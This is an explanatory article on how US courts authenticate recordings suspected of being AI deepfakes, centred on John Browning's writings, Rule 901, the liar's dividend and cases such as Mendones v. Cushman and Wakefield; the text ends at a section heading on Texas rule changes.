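# John G. Browning on deepfake evidence and how courts should authenticate recordings

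## Who John Browning is and what the authentication rule requires

John G. Browning is a retired Texas appellate judge who teaches law at Faulkner University in Montgomery, Alabama, and writes about how new technology affects lawyers and courts. His subjects include deepfake evidence, meaning audio, video or images that someone has made or altered with AI and that a party offers in court as a record of something real. Federal courts in the United States test such items under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the same rule they use for a signed letter or an old photograph, and Texas has a rule much like it. The rule sets a low bar, and judges, scholars and rule-makers now disagree about whether it is high enough.

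Browning litigated in Texas and Oklahoma for more than 37 years, according to his biography in *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law*, a program of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. He served as a justice on Texas' Fifth District Court of Appeals in Dallas and joined the Faulkner faculty in 2021. He was the first chair of the State Bar of Texas task force on AI, from its founding in July 2023 until June 2024. The Supreme Court of Alabama appointed him to its AI commission in 2024.

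### What he has written about deepfakes

Very little of Browning's work is about deepfakes. CAAF credits him with five books and more than 75 law review articles, but Faulkner Law's list of his publications, which runs into 2024, has no title on the subject. Two older articles on the list concern digital evidence, both published in the *SMU Science and Technology Law Review*. *Digging for the Digital Dirt* (2011) covers finding and using evidence from social media, and *Burn After Reading* (2013) covers its preservation and destruction. His 2024 articles on AI are mostly about the risks lawyers run when they use chatbots and how judges have responded.

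His recent talks cover the same subject. In *Lawyers Behaving Badly in the Age of AI*, Browning and Brescia count down ten episodes from 2025 and 2026 in which lawyers filed invented case citations or quotations. In May 2026 Browning spoke at a Texas conference on criminal appeals, where his session, according to UT Law CLE's *Ethical Responsibility in Learning How to Use Technology and AI* (2026), was on the ethical duties of appellate lawyers.

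His clearest mentions of deepfakes come in an article on a different topic, in the Summer 2025 issue of *The Journal of Appellate Practice and Process*. In *The Dawn of the “AI Judge”?*, Browning (2025) argues that appellate judges can and should use generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request), provided they are open about it and a human decides the case. He wants clear guidelines and more training for judges. Much of the article surveys what state courts have adopted so far, and he is blunt about the results. Utah's interim rules listed approved chatbots by name and were soon out of date, while New Jersey's principles express good intentions but give little detail.

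Browning mentions AI-made evidence only in passing in that article. He reports that the Supreme Court of Texas, through its advisory committee on rules, has been studying whether the state's evidence rules need revision to deal with material that AI has generated or enhanced. He notes that a white paper from the National Center for State Courts covers deepfakes. He recounts, as an irony, a Minnesota lawsuit about deepfakes in which an expert cited fake sources and the judge wrote that this "shatters his credibility." In the conclusion, he tells judges to stay vigilant about AI's risks, including "the evidentiary challenges of deepfakes." He never explains how a party should authenticate a disputed recording or what standard a judge should apply, so these remarks should not be read as a theory of Rule 901.

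Browning has argued since a 2020 article that the model code for judges should include an explicit duty of technological competence. Forty states have adopted such a duty for lawyers since the American Bar Association changed its model rules in 2012, but the judges' code has no explicit equivalent. One of his reasons is what he calls the "deluge" of technology-related issues and digital evidence in courts. He does not mention deepfakes there, but the argument clearly applies to them, since a judge who knows nothing about how devices create and store files will struggle to assess a claim that someone has forged one.

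Browning was the first chair of the Texas task force, which has said more on the subject than he has. The Texas Supreme Court Advisory Committee's *SCAC Meeting Agenda* (2025) reprints part of a report from a summit the task force held. The report lists deepfakes among its concerns and calls for a fresh look at Texas Rule of Evidence 901. It also recommends considering pretrial hearings for challenges to evidence, and training on metadata, the data stored with a file, such as when and on what device it was made. It is unclear how far Browning shaped these recommendations. In the 2025 article, he also describes himself as a member of the advisory committee's AI subcommittee, although the March 2025 agenda does not list him there.

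### What counts as a deepfake

*Challenging the Foundations of “Deepfake” Evidence* (Edwards, 2025), an article for Wisconsin lawyers, describes deepfakes as fake images of human beings, including their speech, that appear real. That definition is a little narrow for courtroom purposes, because an AI-made picture of a damaged roof, with no person in it, can mislead a jury just as well.

FindLaw, a legal information site, gives the plainer example of a fake video that looks like doorbell camera footage of a car accident. Suppose a driver uses such a clip to show that the other car ran a red light. The clip is a deepfake if software generated the whole scene, or if the camera filmed the crash and the driver later used AI to turn a green light red. A genuine clip that starts too late to show who had the right of way may be unfair, but it is not a deepfake, because what it shows did happen.

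AI-made evidence doesn't raise this problem when a party openly offers it as the output of an AI system, because both sides then know what it is and argue over whether the system is reliable. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) treats such material separately from suspected deepfakes. Maura Grossman is a professor and Paul Grimm is a retired judge, and much of the American debate starts from their work. In a deepfake dispute, the parties disagree about what the item is. The proponent, the party offering the recording, says it is authentic, and the challenger says someone fabricated it.

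### Rule 901(a): what the judge decides and what the jury decides

Authentication means showing that an item of evidence is what the party offering it says it is. Rule 901(a) requires that party to produce "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that it is. Under this standard, the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that a video is real. If so, the jury hears the dispute and decides whether it is.

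In the doorbell clip example, the first driver testifies that the camera is hers, that she downloaded the file the same evening, and that it shows the crash as she remembers it. The other driver testifies that the light was green and that the clip is a fake. Even if the judge privately doubts the first driver and puts the chance that the clip is genuine at 30 percent, the clip still passes Rule 901(a), because a reasonable jury could believe her and therefore find the clip genuine.

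The Texas committee's papers quote a 2021 article in which Grimm, Grossman and the computer scientist Gordon Cormack call the threshold a mere preponderance, "51%, or slightly better than a coin toss." A preponderance means more likely than not, the usual standard of proof in civil cases. But the judge only has to decide that a jury could find the recording authentic by that standard, so the bar at the judge's stage is lower than a coin toss.

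Three other provisions surround the rule:

- Rule 104(a) gives the judge alone most preliminary questions about admissibility, such as whether a witness qualifies as an expert, and the judge decides them on the more-likely-than-not standard.
- Rule 104(b) governs evidence that is relevant only if some further fact is true, and the evidence may go to the jury once there is enough proof for a jury to find that fact.
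- Rule 403 allows the judge to exclude relevant evidence when a danger such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof.

Authenticity ordinarily falls under Rule 104(b), since a fabricated clip of a crash proves nothing about the crash. The choice between the two parts of Rule 104 can decide whether a jury sees a recording. Under Rule 104(a), the judge who thought the doorbell clip was 30 percent likely to be authentic would have to keep it out. *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence* (2026), an essay in the *Virginia Law Review*, notes that the legal scholar Rebecca Delfino has proposed moving authentication to Rule 104(a).

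Rule 403 already gives a judge who doubts a recording some discretion to exclude it. *Deepfakes in Court*, an article on national security cases, argues that judges who understand the technology can manage suspected deepfakes with the existing rules. But Rule 403 favors admission, because it allows exclusion only when dangers such as unfair prejudice "substantially" outweigh the evidence's value as proof, and the most contested recordings tend to have the most value.

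### Why the bar is low

The rule's drafters left so much to the jury because they thought a mistake by the judge would do little harm. They reasoned that if jurors concluded an item was not authentic, they would disregard it. On this view, Rule 901 exists mainly to keep the jury from wasting time on items that are clearly not what the proponent claims. Daniel Capra, the law professor who serves as reporter to the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, explained this reasoning in a memorandum that the Texas papers quote at length.

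Rule 901(b) lists examples of adequate proof, such as testimony from a witness who knows what the item is. Capra explains that once the party offering the evidence satisfies any one of them, the judge overrules the objection and leaves any remaining doubt to the jury. That party may also combine several partial showings. Rule 902 lists items that need no outside proof of authenticity.

Capra's account depends on two assumptions: that jurors can recognize a fake when the challenger points to it, and that they can disregard it afterward. Convincing deepfakes weaken the first, and Grossman and Grimm expect judges and juries to have serious trouble telling real evidence from fake. *Deepfakes in Court* cites a study in which jurors retained up to 85 percent of what they learned visually and only about 10 percent of what they heard. The study measured memory rather than belief, and genuine video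 is presumably just as memorable. Still, it casts some doubt on the second assumption, because jurors may keep picturing a crash as a fake video showed it even after agreeing that it did not happen that way.

This suggests that the drafters' reasoning is weaker for a realistic video of the event in dispute, though it doesn't show that they were wrong about letters, contracts or ordinary photographs. The Advisory Committee has kept a working text for such videos, draft Rule 901(c), on its agenda.

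### Two possible errors

A court can err by admitting a fake recording or by rejecting a genuine one. Audrey Mitchell writes in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that deepfakes create both risks, since parties could present deepfakes as real or challenge real evidence as deepfaked. Because people know that convincing fakes exist, a person can benefit from calling genuine evidence fake, an advantage scholars call the liar's dividend.

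Unless the quality of proof improves, a rule that keeps out more fakes will also keep out more genuine recordings. If judges required an expert's report before admitting any disputed video, for example, the rule would most hurt people who filmed something real on a phone and cannot pay an expert. The challenger can still attack a wrongly admitted fake in front of the jury, but the jury never sees a genuine recording that a judge wrongly excludes, and the proponent's only remaining hope is an appeal. This is a fair argument for a low bar, as long as juries are reasonably good at catching the fakes that judges admit.

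Stanford's Starling Lab (2026) reports that very few deepfakes have turned up in court, while parties facing damaging authentic evidence have begun to call it fake without support. One reason it gives for the small number of deepfakes is that a lawyer who knowingly offers a fabricated video may lose the license to practice. A few people representing themselves have tried it, and judges rejected their evidence on familiar grounds. Because the count can include only fakes that somebody caught, it is better evidence that false accusations of fakery are already a problem than that fabricated recordings are rare.

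## How to authenticate a recording and how to challenge a suspected fake

Browning sets out no method for authenticating a recording. The closest thing to one is the interim report that the Texas task force issued in January 2024, while he was its chair. The report gives the views of the whole task force, not his alone. The Texas Supreme Court Advisory Committee reprinted it in its papers for August 2024.

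The task force recommended pretrial hearings on disputed exhibits and told family lawyers to run every digital photo through AI detection software, while admitting that the software is "not foolproof." It also wanted predicate manuals, which script the questions a lawyer asks to get an exhibit admitted, to be improved with examples of offering and challenging digital evidence. These recommendations leave out most of the steps for authenticating or challenging a recording, so lawyers have to piece them together from the rules of evidence and practitioners' guides.

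### Proving that a recording is genuine

The proponent should start by keeping the original file. Messaging apps often compress videos and strip out metadata, so a lawyer's copy may hold much less information than the original on the phone. The driver with the doorbell clip should leave the original in her camera account, download a copy, and record the copy's hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one frame would change the hash. A matching hash therefore protects her against a claim that someone altered the file after she downloaded it, but it doesn't prove anything about what happened before then.

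She should also write down who has held the file, when, and how it passed from one person to the next. Gaps in that history can keep a recording out of evidence. FindLaw reports that in *Matter of M.S.*, New York's highest court found the foundation for some video clips inadequate. The original camera feed was unavailable, nobody could explain a significant part of the chain of custody, and the party offering the clips did not produce the physical devices at trial. Now that deepfakes are common, the court thought it risky to rely only on details in a clip that match known facts, because a forger can copy them.

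Maryland's supreme court was less strict in *Mooney v. State* (2024), holding that a proponent can authenticate a video with a mix of testimony and circumstantial evidence, even if the witness lacks personal knowledge of every event in it. The two decisions can be reconciled. James Koukios and Tara McGrath, whose article Morrison Foerster (2026) summarizes, expect courts to keep accepting ordinary circumstantial proof when the challenge is speculative, and to demand more when the original is missing or the chain of custody is weak.

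The proponent then has to choose how to authenticate the recording. Rule 901(b) lists several methods, and Rule 902 adds two certificates that can replace a live witness.

| Route | What it proves | How a good fake could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(1), a witness with knowledge | Someone who knows the event or the file confirms what it is | The witness lies, or was not there and only recognizes a face |
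| 901(b)(4), distinctive characteristics | The content and circumstances fit the claimed source | The forger copies nicknames, habits of speech or the furniture in a room |
| 901(b)(5), voice identification | Someone who knows the voice recognizes it | A cloned voice sounds the same |
| 901(b)(9), a process or system | The camera or system produces accurate recordings | Nobody checks that this file came from that system |
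| 902(13), certificate for a system's record | A qualified person certifies in writing that the system is accurate | Nobody checks that this file came from that system |
| 902(14), certificate for a copy | The copy matches its source, usually because the hashes match | The source file was already fake |

The certificates can spare a witness from testifying in person, but they do not lower the standard. The Texas Supreme Court Advisory Committee quotes Grimm, Grossman and Cormack, who insist that a certificate give the same detail as live testimony, without "boilerplate or conclusory assertions." Rule 902(14) is easy to misread because a certificate that a copy is exact does not show that the original is genuine. An examiner who copies a fake video from a phone can truthfully certify the copy. As of March 2025, Texas had no equivalent of either provision, although its lawyers could use a business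 records affidavit where one applied.

A careful proponent combines methods of authentication that fail in different ways. The driver can testify that she saw the crash, and the camera company can certify when its server received the clip and that her copy matches the stored one. To get a fake past both, she would have to lie under oath and get her forgery onto the company's server. Lawyers have reason to run these checks on their own client's recording before anyone else does, and Louisiana law requires them to make reasonable checks.

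### When a relative identifies a cloned voice

Suppose a woman offers a voicemail in which her former husband threatens her, and his sister, who has known him for forty years, sincerely testifies that the voice is his. Rule 901(b)(5) requires little more than this testimony. Mitchell reports that in *United States v. Khalilian*, the defense argued that a voice recording might be a deepfake, and the court thought testimony from a witness who knew the voice was "probably enough to get it in."

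The sister's testimony proves only that the recording sounds like her brother. Until recently that was good evidence that he had spoken, because few people could imitate him well enough to fool his family. But the Texas task force noted that cloning software needs only one sample of a person's voice, and a former spouse may have years of voicemails. If the clone is good, the sister will give the same honest testimony whether the message is real or forged, so her testimony cannot help a judge decide which it is.

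The federal Advisory Committee acknowledged this in a May 2024 report, writing that traditional methods such as familiarity with a voice "might need to be tweaked." Practice has been slow to change. According to the ABA Journal, a panel at the American Bar Association's 2026 technology conference that included the federal judge Xavier Rodriguez thought a court would probably accept threatening audio in a domestic case as valid.

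Phone records can help, but the task force warned that caller ID spoofing, which makes a call appear to come from someone else's number, may make the phone company's records seem to confirm a forgery. The former husband's lawyer should therefore get the records of his outgoing calls as well as her incoming ones, because a spoofed call should be missing from his.

Witnesses who identify faces raise a similar problem under Rule 901(b)(1). Starling Lab suggests judges could adopt what is now a minority reading of the rule and let a witness authenticate a video only if that person was at the scene. This would stop someone who merely recognizes the defendant on screen from vouching for the whole clip. It would also keep out genuine security footage of an empty parking lot, unless the proponent could prove the camera system reliable under Rule 901(b)(9).

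### Challenging a suspected fake

A challenger should first ask for the native file, the file as the device created it, with its metadata. EDRM's *Detecting Deep Fakes* (2026) introduces a practice guide by Craig Ball, a Texas lawyer and forensic examiner. The guide covers demands for native files, written questions, requests that the other side admit specific facts, records from third parties and, where necessary, a forensic examination of the device. The first few steps cost little, and the answers may show whether a forensic examination is worth paying for.

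In *Litigation Strategies for Deepfake Evidence*, Delfino supplies a model interrogatory, a written question that the other side must answer under oath. It covers who was involved in making the recording, what steps they took, and who has had the original or any copy since. Specific answers give the challenger people to question and dates to compare with the metadata. An evasive answer also helps, because it gives the judge a concrete reason to look further.

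All this has to happen early. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, tells lawyers to review the other side's digital evidence before trial and to hire a forensic expert promptly if something looks wrong. *Deepfakes in Court* urges judges to hold an evidentiary hearing well before trial and then to weigh the recording under Rule 403. The challenger needs specific grounds for that hearing, since courts are reluctant to open an inquiry just because a party claims a recording is fake.

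A challenger with a persuasive expert may still lose on authentication, because Rule 901(a) sets a low standard for it. The challenger can then argue for exclusion under Rule 403 and, if that fails, have the same expert testify before the jury.

### What experts cost and how far to trust detection software

A forensic examiner can find things a lawyer would miss, such as metadata that does not match the phone model or traces of editing software on the device. The Texas task force expected "significant costs" for expert testimony whenever a party challenges evidence as a deepfake. Delfino advises lawyers to weigh the expense against the content of the video and the value of the case. As a modest hypothetical, an examiner who charges $400 an hour and spends fifteen hours on the file, the report and the testimony costs $6,000. That is reasonable in a million-dollar injury claim, but it is more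 than the amount at stake in a $4,000 dispute over a bumper. Kellner (2025), in *The End of Reality?*, treats who pays these fees as a question of access to justice, which seems right given how many people in family and housing courts cannot afford a lawyer.

Detection software is cheaper but much less dependable. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* describes tools that score well on clean test data but fail on messier material. Even basic processing, such as applying a filter, can make them fail. This is a serious problem in court because many recordings have already passed through several phones and apps. *Deepfakes in Court* also describes existing detectors as unreliable and biased.

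Another weakness of the task force's advice to screen every photo is that even good software can give mostly false warnings when few of the photos are fake. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine photos. If a lawyer runs 1,000 photos and 10 are fake, the software will flag 9 of the fakes and about 50 of the 990 genuine photos, so roughly five out of six warnings will be false. A warning therefore gives the lawyer good reason to ask for the native file, but not to tell a judge that the other side has forged evidence. A clean result also does not prove that a photo is genuine.

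### Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield

The best-documented American case of deepfakes offered as real evidence is a housing dispute in California. The plaintiffs, Ariel and Maridol Mendones, represented themselves, according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. In March 2025 they moved for summary judgment, a ruling in their favor without a trial. Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that AI had created or altered nine of their exhibits, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025).

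Two of the nine were videos that purported to show a witness named Geri Haas. The speaker had a flat voice, did not pause where a person would, and barely changed expression. The lips did not match the words, and the footage looped. Kolakowski also compared the clips with another exhibit, a video that appeared to show the real Haas, and she concluded that the clips showed a different "person."

Other exhibits had cruder faults. In a doorbell camera picture, a man appeared in color against a black-and-white background. Two screenshots of messages, which the plaintiffs said came from different platforms, had what looked like the same menu bar. Michael Berman, in a commentary on the case, adds that the metadata contained items not normally found there, such as a copyright claim, and that the judge suspected someone had added them later.

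At a hearing in June, Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses were dead or that she could not reach them. In July, Kolakowski ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions under oath. Mendones replied that all the videos in the set had used AI and blamed Haas for supplying one of them. But that video's metadata listed the camera as an iPhone 6 Plus, and Kolakowski pointed out that Apple's own AI features require a much newer phone.

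Berman compares this to an earlier case in which an expert showed that the plaintiff's old iPhone could not have displayed an emoji in a supposed text message. The comparison makes the argument in *Mendones* look slightly stronger than it is, because a phone that cannot run Apple's AI features can still store a video made with other software. The stronger point is that the metadata described an ordinary camera recording while Mendones herself said AI was involved, so at least one of the two was misleading.

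Kolakowski found that the two Haas videos were deepfakes and that three other exhibits were AI-generated or materially altered. The plaintiffs requested a hearing by contesting her tentative ruling but failed to appear. She then dismissed the case with prejudice on September 9, 2025, which means they cannot file it again. She considered excluding only the bad exhibits but called that "effectively toothless," because other fakes might go undetected. She declined to refer the plaintiffs for prosecution. Futurism reports that in November she refused to reconsider.

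A better fake might well have passed. Kolakowski caught these by eye, helped by clumsy animation, careless metadata and the luck of having a genuine video of the same woman. Better software would have fixed the animation, and a more careful forger would have cleaned up the metadata. She also suspected the other four exhibits but wrote that the court lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to resolve the question. Because she was ruling on sanctions for false evidence, the case is a poor guide to how a judge would apply Rule 901(a) to a convincing video supported by a live witness's testimony.

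### Whether people can tell by looking

Most people would probably do worse than Kolakowski did. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, the participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). They were at chance on images and audio, and below chance on video and text.

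Participants too often accepted synthetic images and audio as real, an error that could hurt the man with the cloned voice. They also too often dismissed genuine video as fake, which could hurt the driver with the doorbell clip. Legal training made no difference. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, and people were most confident about the type of media they judged least accurately.

Scores below chance may partly reflect which 28 items the researchers chose, since a set with odd-looking genuine videos and polished fakes would lower scores. Jurors also hear witnesses and see records, which may correct a mistaken first impression. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier would have courts routinely consider technical screening, the file's origin, its chain of custody and expert help, without treating any one tool as decisive. The original file and a clear record of who held it are affordable even for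 a party who cannot pay for an expert.

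## How to answer a claim that genuine evidence is fake

In his main writing on AI and the courts, Browning does not give a view of the liar's dividend, define the term, or propose a remedy.

*The Other Side Says Your Evidence Is A Deepfake. Now What?* (Ferraro and Gurney, 2022) credits the term "liar's dividend" to the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, citing their 2019 article in the *California Law Review*. As deepfakes become better known, false denials become easier to believe. Suppose a juror once thought that one clear video in 1,000 was fake and now thinks it is one in 20. This changes little in a civil case, because the juror still thinks the video is 95 percent likely to be real, far above the 50 percent threshold. In a criminal trial that depends on the video, a one-in-20 chance of fakery might be enough for reasonable doubt.

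A false denial can also work long before trial. In March 2021, a Pennsylvania prosecutor charged a woman with harassment and said publicly that she had spread deepfake videos of her daughter's cheerleading teammates, some showing them drinking and vaping. Two months later, the police dropped the deepfake allegation for lack of evidence. Ferraro and Gurney think the videos were probably real and that the students and their parents called them fake to avoid embarrassment.

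### How courts have ruled

Guy Reffitt went on trial in early 2022 for his part in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. Prosecutors played video from his own helmet camera, in which he said he would "take the Capitol." His lawyer asked an FBI agent, Stacy Shahrani, whether she had heard of deepfakes. The judge asked the lawyer what good-faith basis he had for the question, and let him continue once he said he would ask whether anyone had altered the exhibits. The lawyer offered no evidence that anyone had altered them.

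Shahrani answered that she had no reason to think the images were deepfakes, but had not checked and was "woefully underprepared" to discuss the subject. The jury convicted Reffitt on every count. Ferraro and Gurney advise prosecutors to prepare such witnesses better. Shahrani could have examined the files for signs of manipulation beforehand and given the jury her opinion.

In August 2022, the defendant in *United States v. Doolin*, another Capitol riot case, refused to agree that videos from YouTube were authentic. He cited the lack of a chain of custody and well-known fakes of Barack Obama and Nancy Pelosi, but no evidence that anyone had altered these videos. Prosecutors replied that the videos matched footage from police body cameras and the Capitol's surveillance cameras. According to Kellner, the court allowed the video. Few litigants have as much footage as investigators had in the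 riot cases. ILTA, a legal technology association, describes how those investigators lined up footage from many independent cameras, so a forger would have had to alter all of it consistently.

*Huang v. Tesla* (2023) was a California civil suit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. The dead driver's family wanted to rely on recorded statements by Elon Musk about how safely the cars could drive themselves. Tesla would not confirm that the recordings were genuine, and argued that Musk, like other famous people, was a frequent subject of deepfakes. Mitchell quotes the court's objection that this argument would let famous people avoid responsibility for what they had said by raising the possibility of a deepfake. The court tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath about the statements. This is an easy way to test a denial, since people usually know whether they said something,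 and lying about it under oath is riskier than having a lawyer raise doubts.

The defendant in *United States v. Whitehead* (2024), a New York fraud case, had a more specific challenge to some recorded phone calls. An FBI agent could not confirm whether anyone had altered them before the FBI received them. The jury heard this on cross-examination but still convicted him, and the judge found that the jury could reasonably accept the recordings. William Matthewman, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, cites the case as an example of a legitimate challenge in *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom* (2026).

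*United States v. Belt*, a murder case from a South Dakota reservation, split the judges who heard it on appeal in 2026. Favro recounts in *New Court Case Exemplifies Evidentiary Challenges with Deepfakes* that the victim's aunt had a Ring home security camera that recorded much of the attack. The footage had gaps, the longest more than 22 minutes, and a car ran over the victim during one of them. The defendants said that one of the victim's sisters had been driving and that the aunt had deleted footage to protect her. The aunt was not available at trial to explain the gaps.

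A majority of the Eighth Circuit panel upheld the convictions because the video fit the eyewitness accounts and the gaps seemed too random to be deliberate deletions. In any case, the majority held, gaps affect how much weight a jury gives a recording, not whether the jury may see it. Judge Jane Kelly dissented because the FBI agent who downloaded the clips never learned what model the camera was, or whether it recorded continuously or only when something moved, so nobody could say whether the gaps were normal. When the court refused to rehear the case, Judge Ralph Erickson also dissented, arguing that trial judges should screen video more strictly now that AI can generate it.

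*Belt* is an awkward example of the liar's dividend, though Favro connects the two. The defendants alleged that someone had deleted real footage, not that AI had fabricated any, and the footage plainly had gaps.

The Iowa Supreme Court decided a much clearer case, *State v. Amyda*, on October 9, 2026. A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognized her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. The police never found the device that made the video or established the file's history. Brown reports in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (2026) that the defense cited publicized examples of deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

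The court held that her testimony was enough to authenticate it. The court also rejected an argument under the rule on duplicates, which lets a party use a copy unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity. It said that speculation about AI does not raise such a question. Her testimony was stronger than the matching details that worried New York's highest court in *Matter of M.S.*, because few people could have copied what she recognized.

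### What the challenger has to point to

These rulings suggest a rough test. A challenger will not keep a recording out just by saying that deepfakes exist, but one who identifies a specific problem with it, such as a gap or an unexplained period before the police received it, can usually argue the point to the jury. Excluding the recording takes more than that, and may depend less on the challenger's evidence than on how weak the proponent's proof is.

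Rule 901(a) does not require the challenger to show anything, but merely suggesting that the evidence is fake gives the judge no reason to find the proponent's testimony insufficient. The rule on duplicates comes closer to requiring evidence from the challenger, so the part of *Amyda* about that rule may be useful to other courts.

Judges have sometimes let lawyers challenge recordings without giving specifics. Reffitt's lawyer could ask about deepfakes without any evidence of one. In Kyle Rittenhouse's 2021 homicide trial in Wisconsin, the defense objected that zooming in on a video with an iPad would let Apple's software add detail that wasn't in the original. The judge made the prosecution prove otherwise and gave it 15 minutes to find an expert. The prosecution produced none and showed the jury the original clips without zooming in. That dispute was about enhancement rather than fabrication,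 but a vague claim about AI still shifted the burden of proof.

Law360's *Texas Pulse* reports that very few federal judges have handled deepfake challenges, so the test could easily change. Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact in the Face of AI* says that attempts to exploit the liar's dividend by calling real evidence fake have failed in court. But successes are unlikely to appear in published rulings, because no opinion will record that a false denial persuaded a juror to acquit or a plaintiff to settle for less.

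### When the challenger has no expert and no original file

The test is reasonably fair to someone who can examine the original file. It is less fair to a man whose former wife submits as evidence a threatening voicemail in what sounds like his voice. If the voicemail is forged, the evidence of forgery may be on her phone or on the computer used to make it, and he has neither device.

Even without an expert, he can swear that he never left the message, produce his outgoing call records and show where he was at the time. Such specific evidence should be enough for a judge to order his former wife to hand over the native file. Judges should require less evidence at this stage than they would before excluding the recording, because otherwise a challenger would need the file to prove that he should get it.

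Matthewman would require the challenger to meet a standard close to reasonable suspicion or probable cause, which he expects would take expert or direct testimony. The former husband could give direct testimony himself. A criminal defendant would find this harder, because testifying carries risks even at a pretrial hearing. Rule 104(d) protects a defendant who testifies on a preliminary question from cross-examination about the rest of the case, but does not settle whether prosecutors may use that testimony later. Federal courts can pay for an expert when a criminal defendant cannot afford one. Civil litigants have no similar right, although Judge Rodriguez told the ABA Journal's audience at the 2026 technology conference that all parties may have to "expert up."

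The test can miss fake evidence, as shown by a case that Matthewman takes from press reports. A confidential informant in Texas allegedly gave federal prosecutors fake audiovisual evidence, and they indicted an innocent person. Neither the prosecution nor the defense noticed the fabrication, which was revealed only when the informant pleaded guilty in his own case. If the accused had simply said that the recording was fake, a court applying the reasoning in *Amyda* might well have called the claim speculation.

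One response is to count missing information against the party offering the evidence, as Judge Kelly would have done in *Belt*. That seems right when the government could have recorded a camera's settings but didn't. But it would be a bad general rule, because in cases like *Amyda* the person who filmed the abuse may also control the phone. If courts always demanded the original, an abuser could defeat the evidence by throwing the phone away.

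### Stopping baseless claims

The most direct remedy is to make the challenger show some basis for the claim before the jury hears it. Matthewman advises a party facing a baseless deepfake claim to raise it with the judge as early as possible, by pretrial motion. The judge could then forbid the argument, or allow it with a cautionary instruction if it has some support. Matthewman's example is a plaintiff who was caught on a store's camera faking a fall and wants to tell the jury, without evidence, that the store could have altered the video. Draft Rule 901(c) would also start by requiring a similar showing from the challenger.

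A party who loses a pretrial ruling on admissibility may still, under Rule 104(e), give the jury evidence that bears on the recording's weight. The judge can therefore exclude bare speculation that the recording is fake, but not testimony from witnesses who really dispute it. If the judge bars a criminal defendant from challenging the recording at all, the defendant is likely to argue on appeal that he could not present his defense.

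Ferraro and Gurney cite American Bar Association standards under which defense lawyers should not object without a reasonable basis, and professional rules against frivolous arguments and baseless denials of fact. Under the same standards, defense lawyers should examine the prosecution's evidence, which can include having it retested. A lawyer can meet both duties by demanding proof that evidence is authentic without alleging that it is fake. Doolin's lawyer was entitled to refuse to agree that the YouTube videos were authentic and to make the government prove it, but would have needed some reason to believe that someone fabricated them before telling a jury so.

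These duties work less well when a client insists that a recording is fake, because the lawyer may be unable to tell whether the client is sincere or lying. The professional rules also do not bind people who represent themselves.

In a federal civil case, the party offering a recording can make a false denial expensive. The driver with the doorbell clip can formally ask the other driver to admit that it is genuine. If he refuses and she later proves that it is, Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure generally makes him pay her reasonable costs of doing so, unless he had reasonable grounds to think he might win on the point. This helps only if he has money, and criminal cases have no equivalent.

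Heavier sanctions are possible but harder to justify. Browning and Brescia list penalties for invented citations, including nearly $86,000 in one Florida case and a default judgment against a lawyer's client in New York. Anyone can look up a citation and find that the case does not exist, but before punishing a false claim of fakery, a judge would have to decide that the recording is genuine and that the person who denied it knew this or had no basis for the denial. Matthewman calls for severe sanctions against people who offer deepfakes, but he does not list any for people who falsely claim that evidence is a deepfake.

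He wants new jury instructions to keep parties from gaining a liar's dividend, but he gives no wording. The closest he comes is a draft note to Proposed Rule 707, which suggests telling jurors not to presume that evidence is reliable, or unreliable, just because a machine produced it. That note concerns material a party openly offers as machine output. For the doorbell clip, a judge might instead tell jurors that the existence of deepfakes is not evidence that this clip is one, and that they should decide from the testimony and records about it. Matthewman also leaves open what standard of proof jurors should apply.

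### Jurors who need no prompting

Some jurors will doubt a recording even if nobody in court calls it fake. Pfefferkorn (2020), in *“Deepfakes” in the Courtroom*, warned of a "reverse CSI effect," named after the television drama that some lawyers blame for making jurors want forensic proof. Jurors might give a video little weight unless the proponent shows that verification software captured it or pays for tests showing it is not a deepfake. A study by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier gives this worry some support. Its participants too often dismissed genuine video, although they judged the clips without hearing any witnesses.

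The remedies for baseless claims don't work on these jurors, because there is no claim for the judge to screen and no lawyer to sanction. An instruction might even suggest fakery to jurors who had not thought of it, so a judge has good reason to wait until someone raises the subject before giving one. The driver and her lawyer can do more. She can explain how her camera works and how she saved the clip, even if the other side agrees that it is authentic, and her lawyer can ask during jury selection, where the court allows it, whether anyone would find it hard to believe a video.

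Authenticating a recording may not be enough when jurors distrust people rather than technology. In *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence*, the law professor Edward Cheng asks what will happen to sources that some jurors already tend to distrust. If a juror thinks the police would forge a video, a police witness who certifies the copy is unlikely to help, and a recording from an unconnected bystander may persuade that juror more than any technical proof.

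## Whether to change the rules of evidence, and how

Browning argues for adding an explicit duty of technological competence to the code of conduct for judges. In his 2025 article, he proposes no amendment to the rules of evidence and mentions only that the Supreme Court of Texas has been studying its own rules. However, he has sat on two Texas bodies that considered the question.

### What Texas considered

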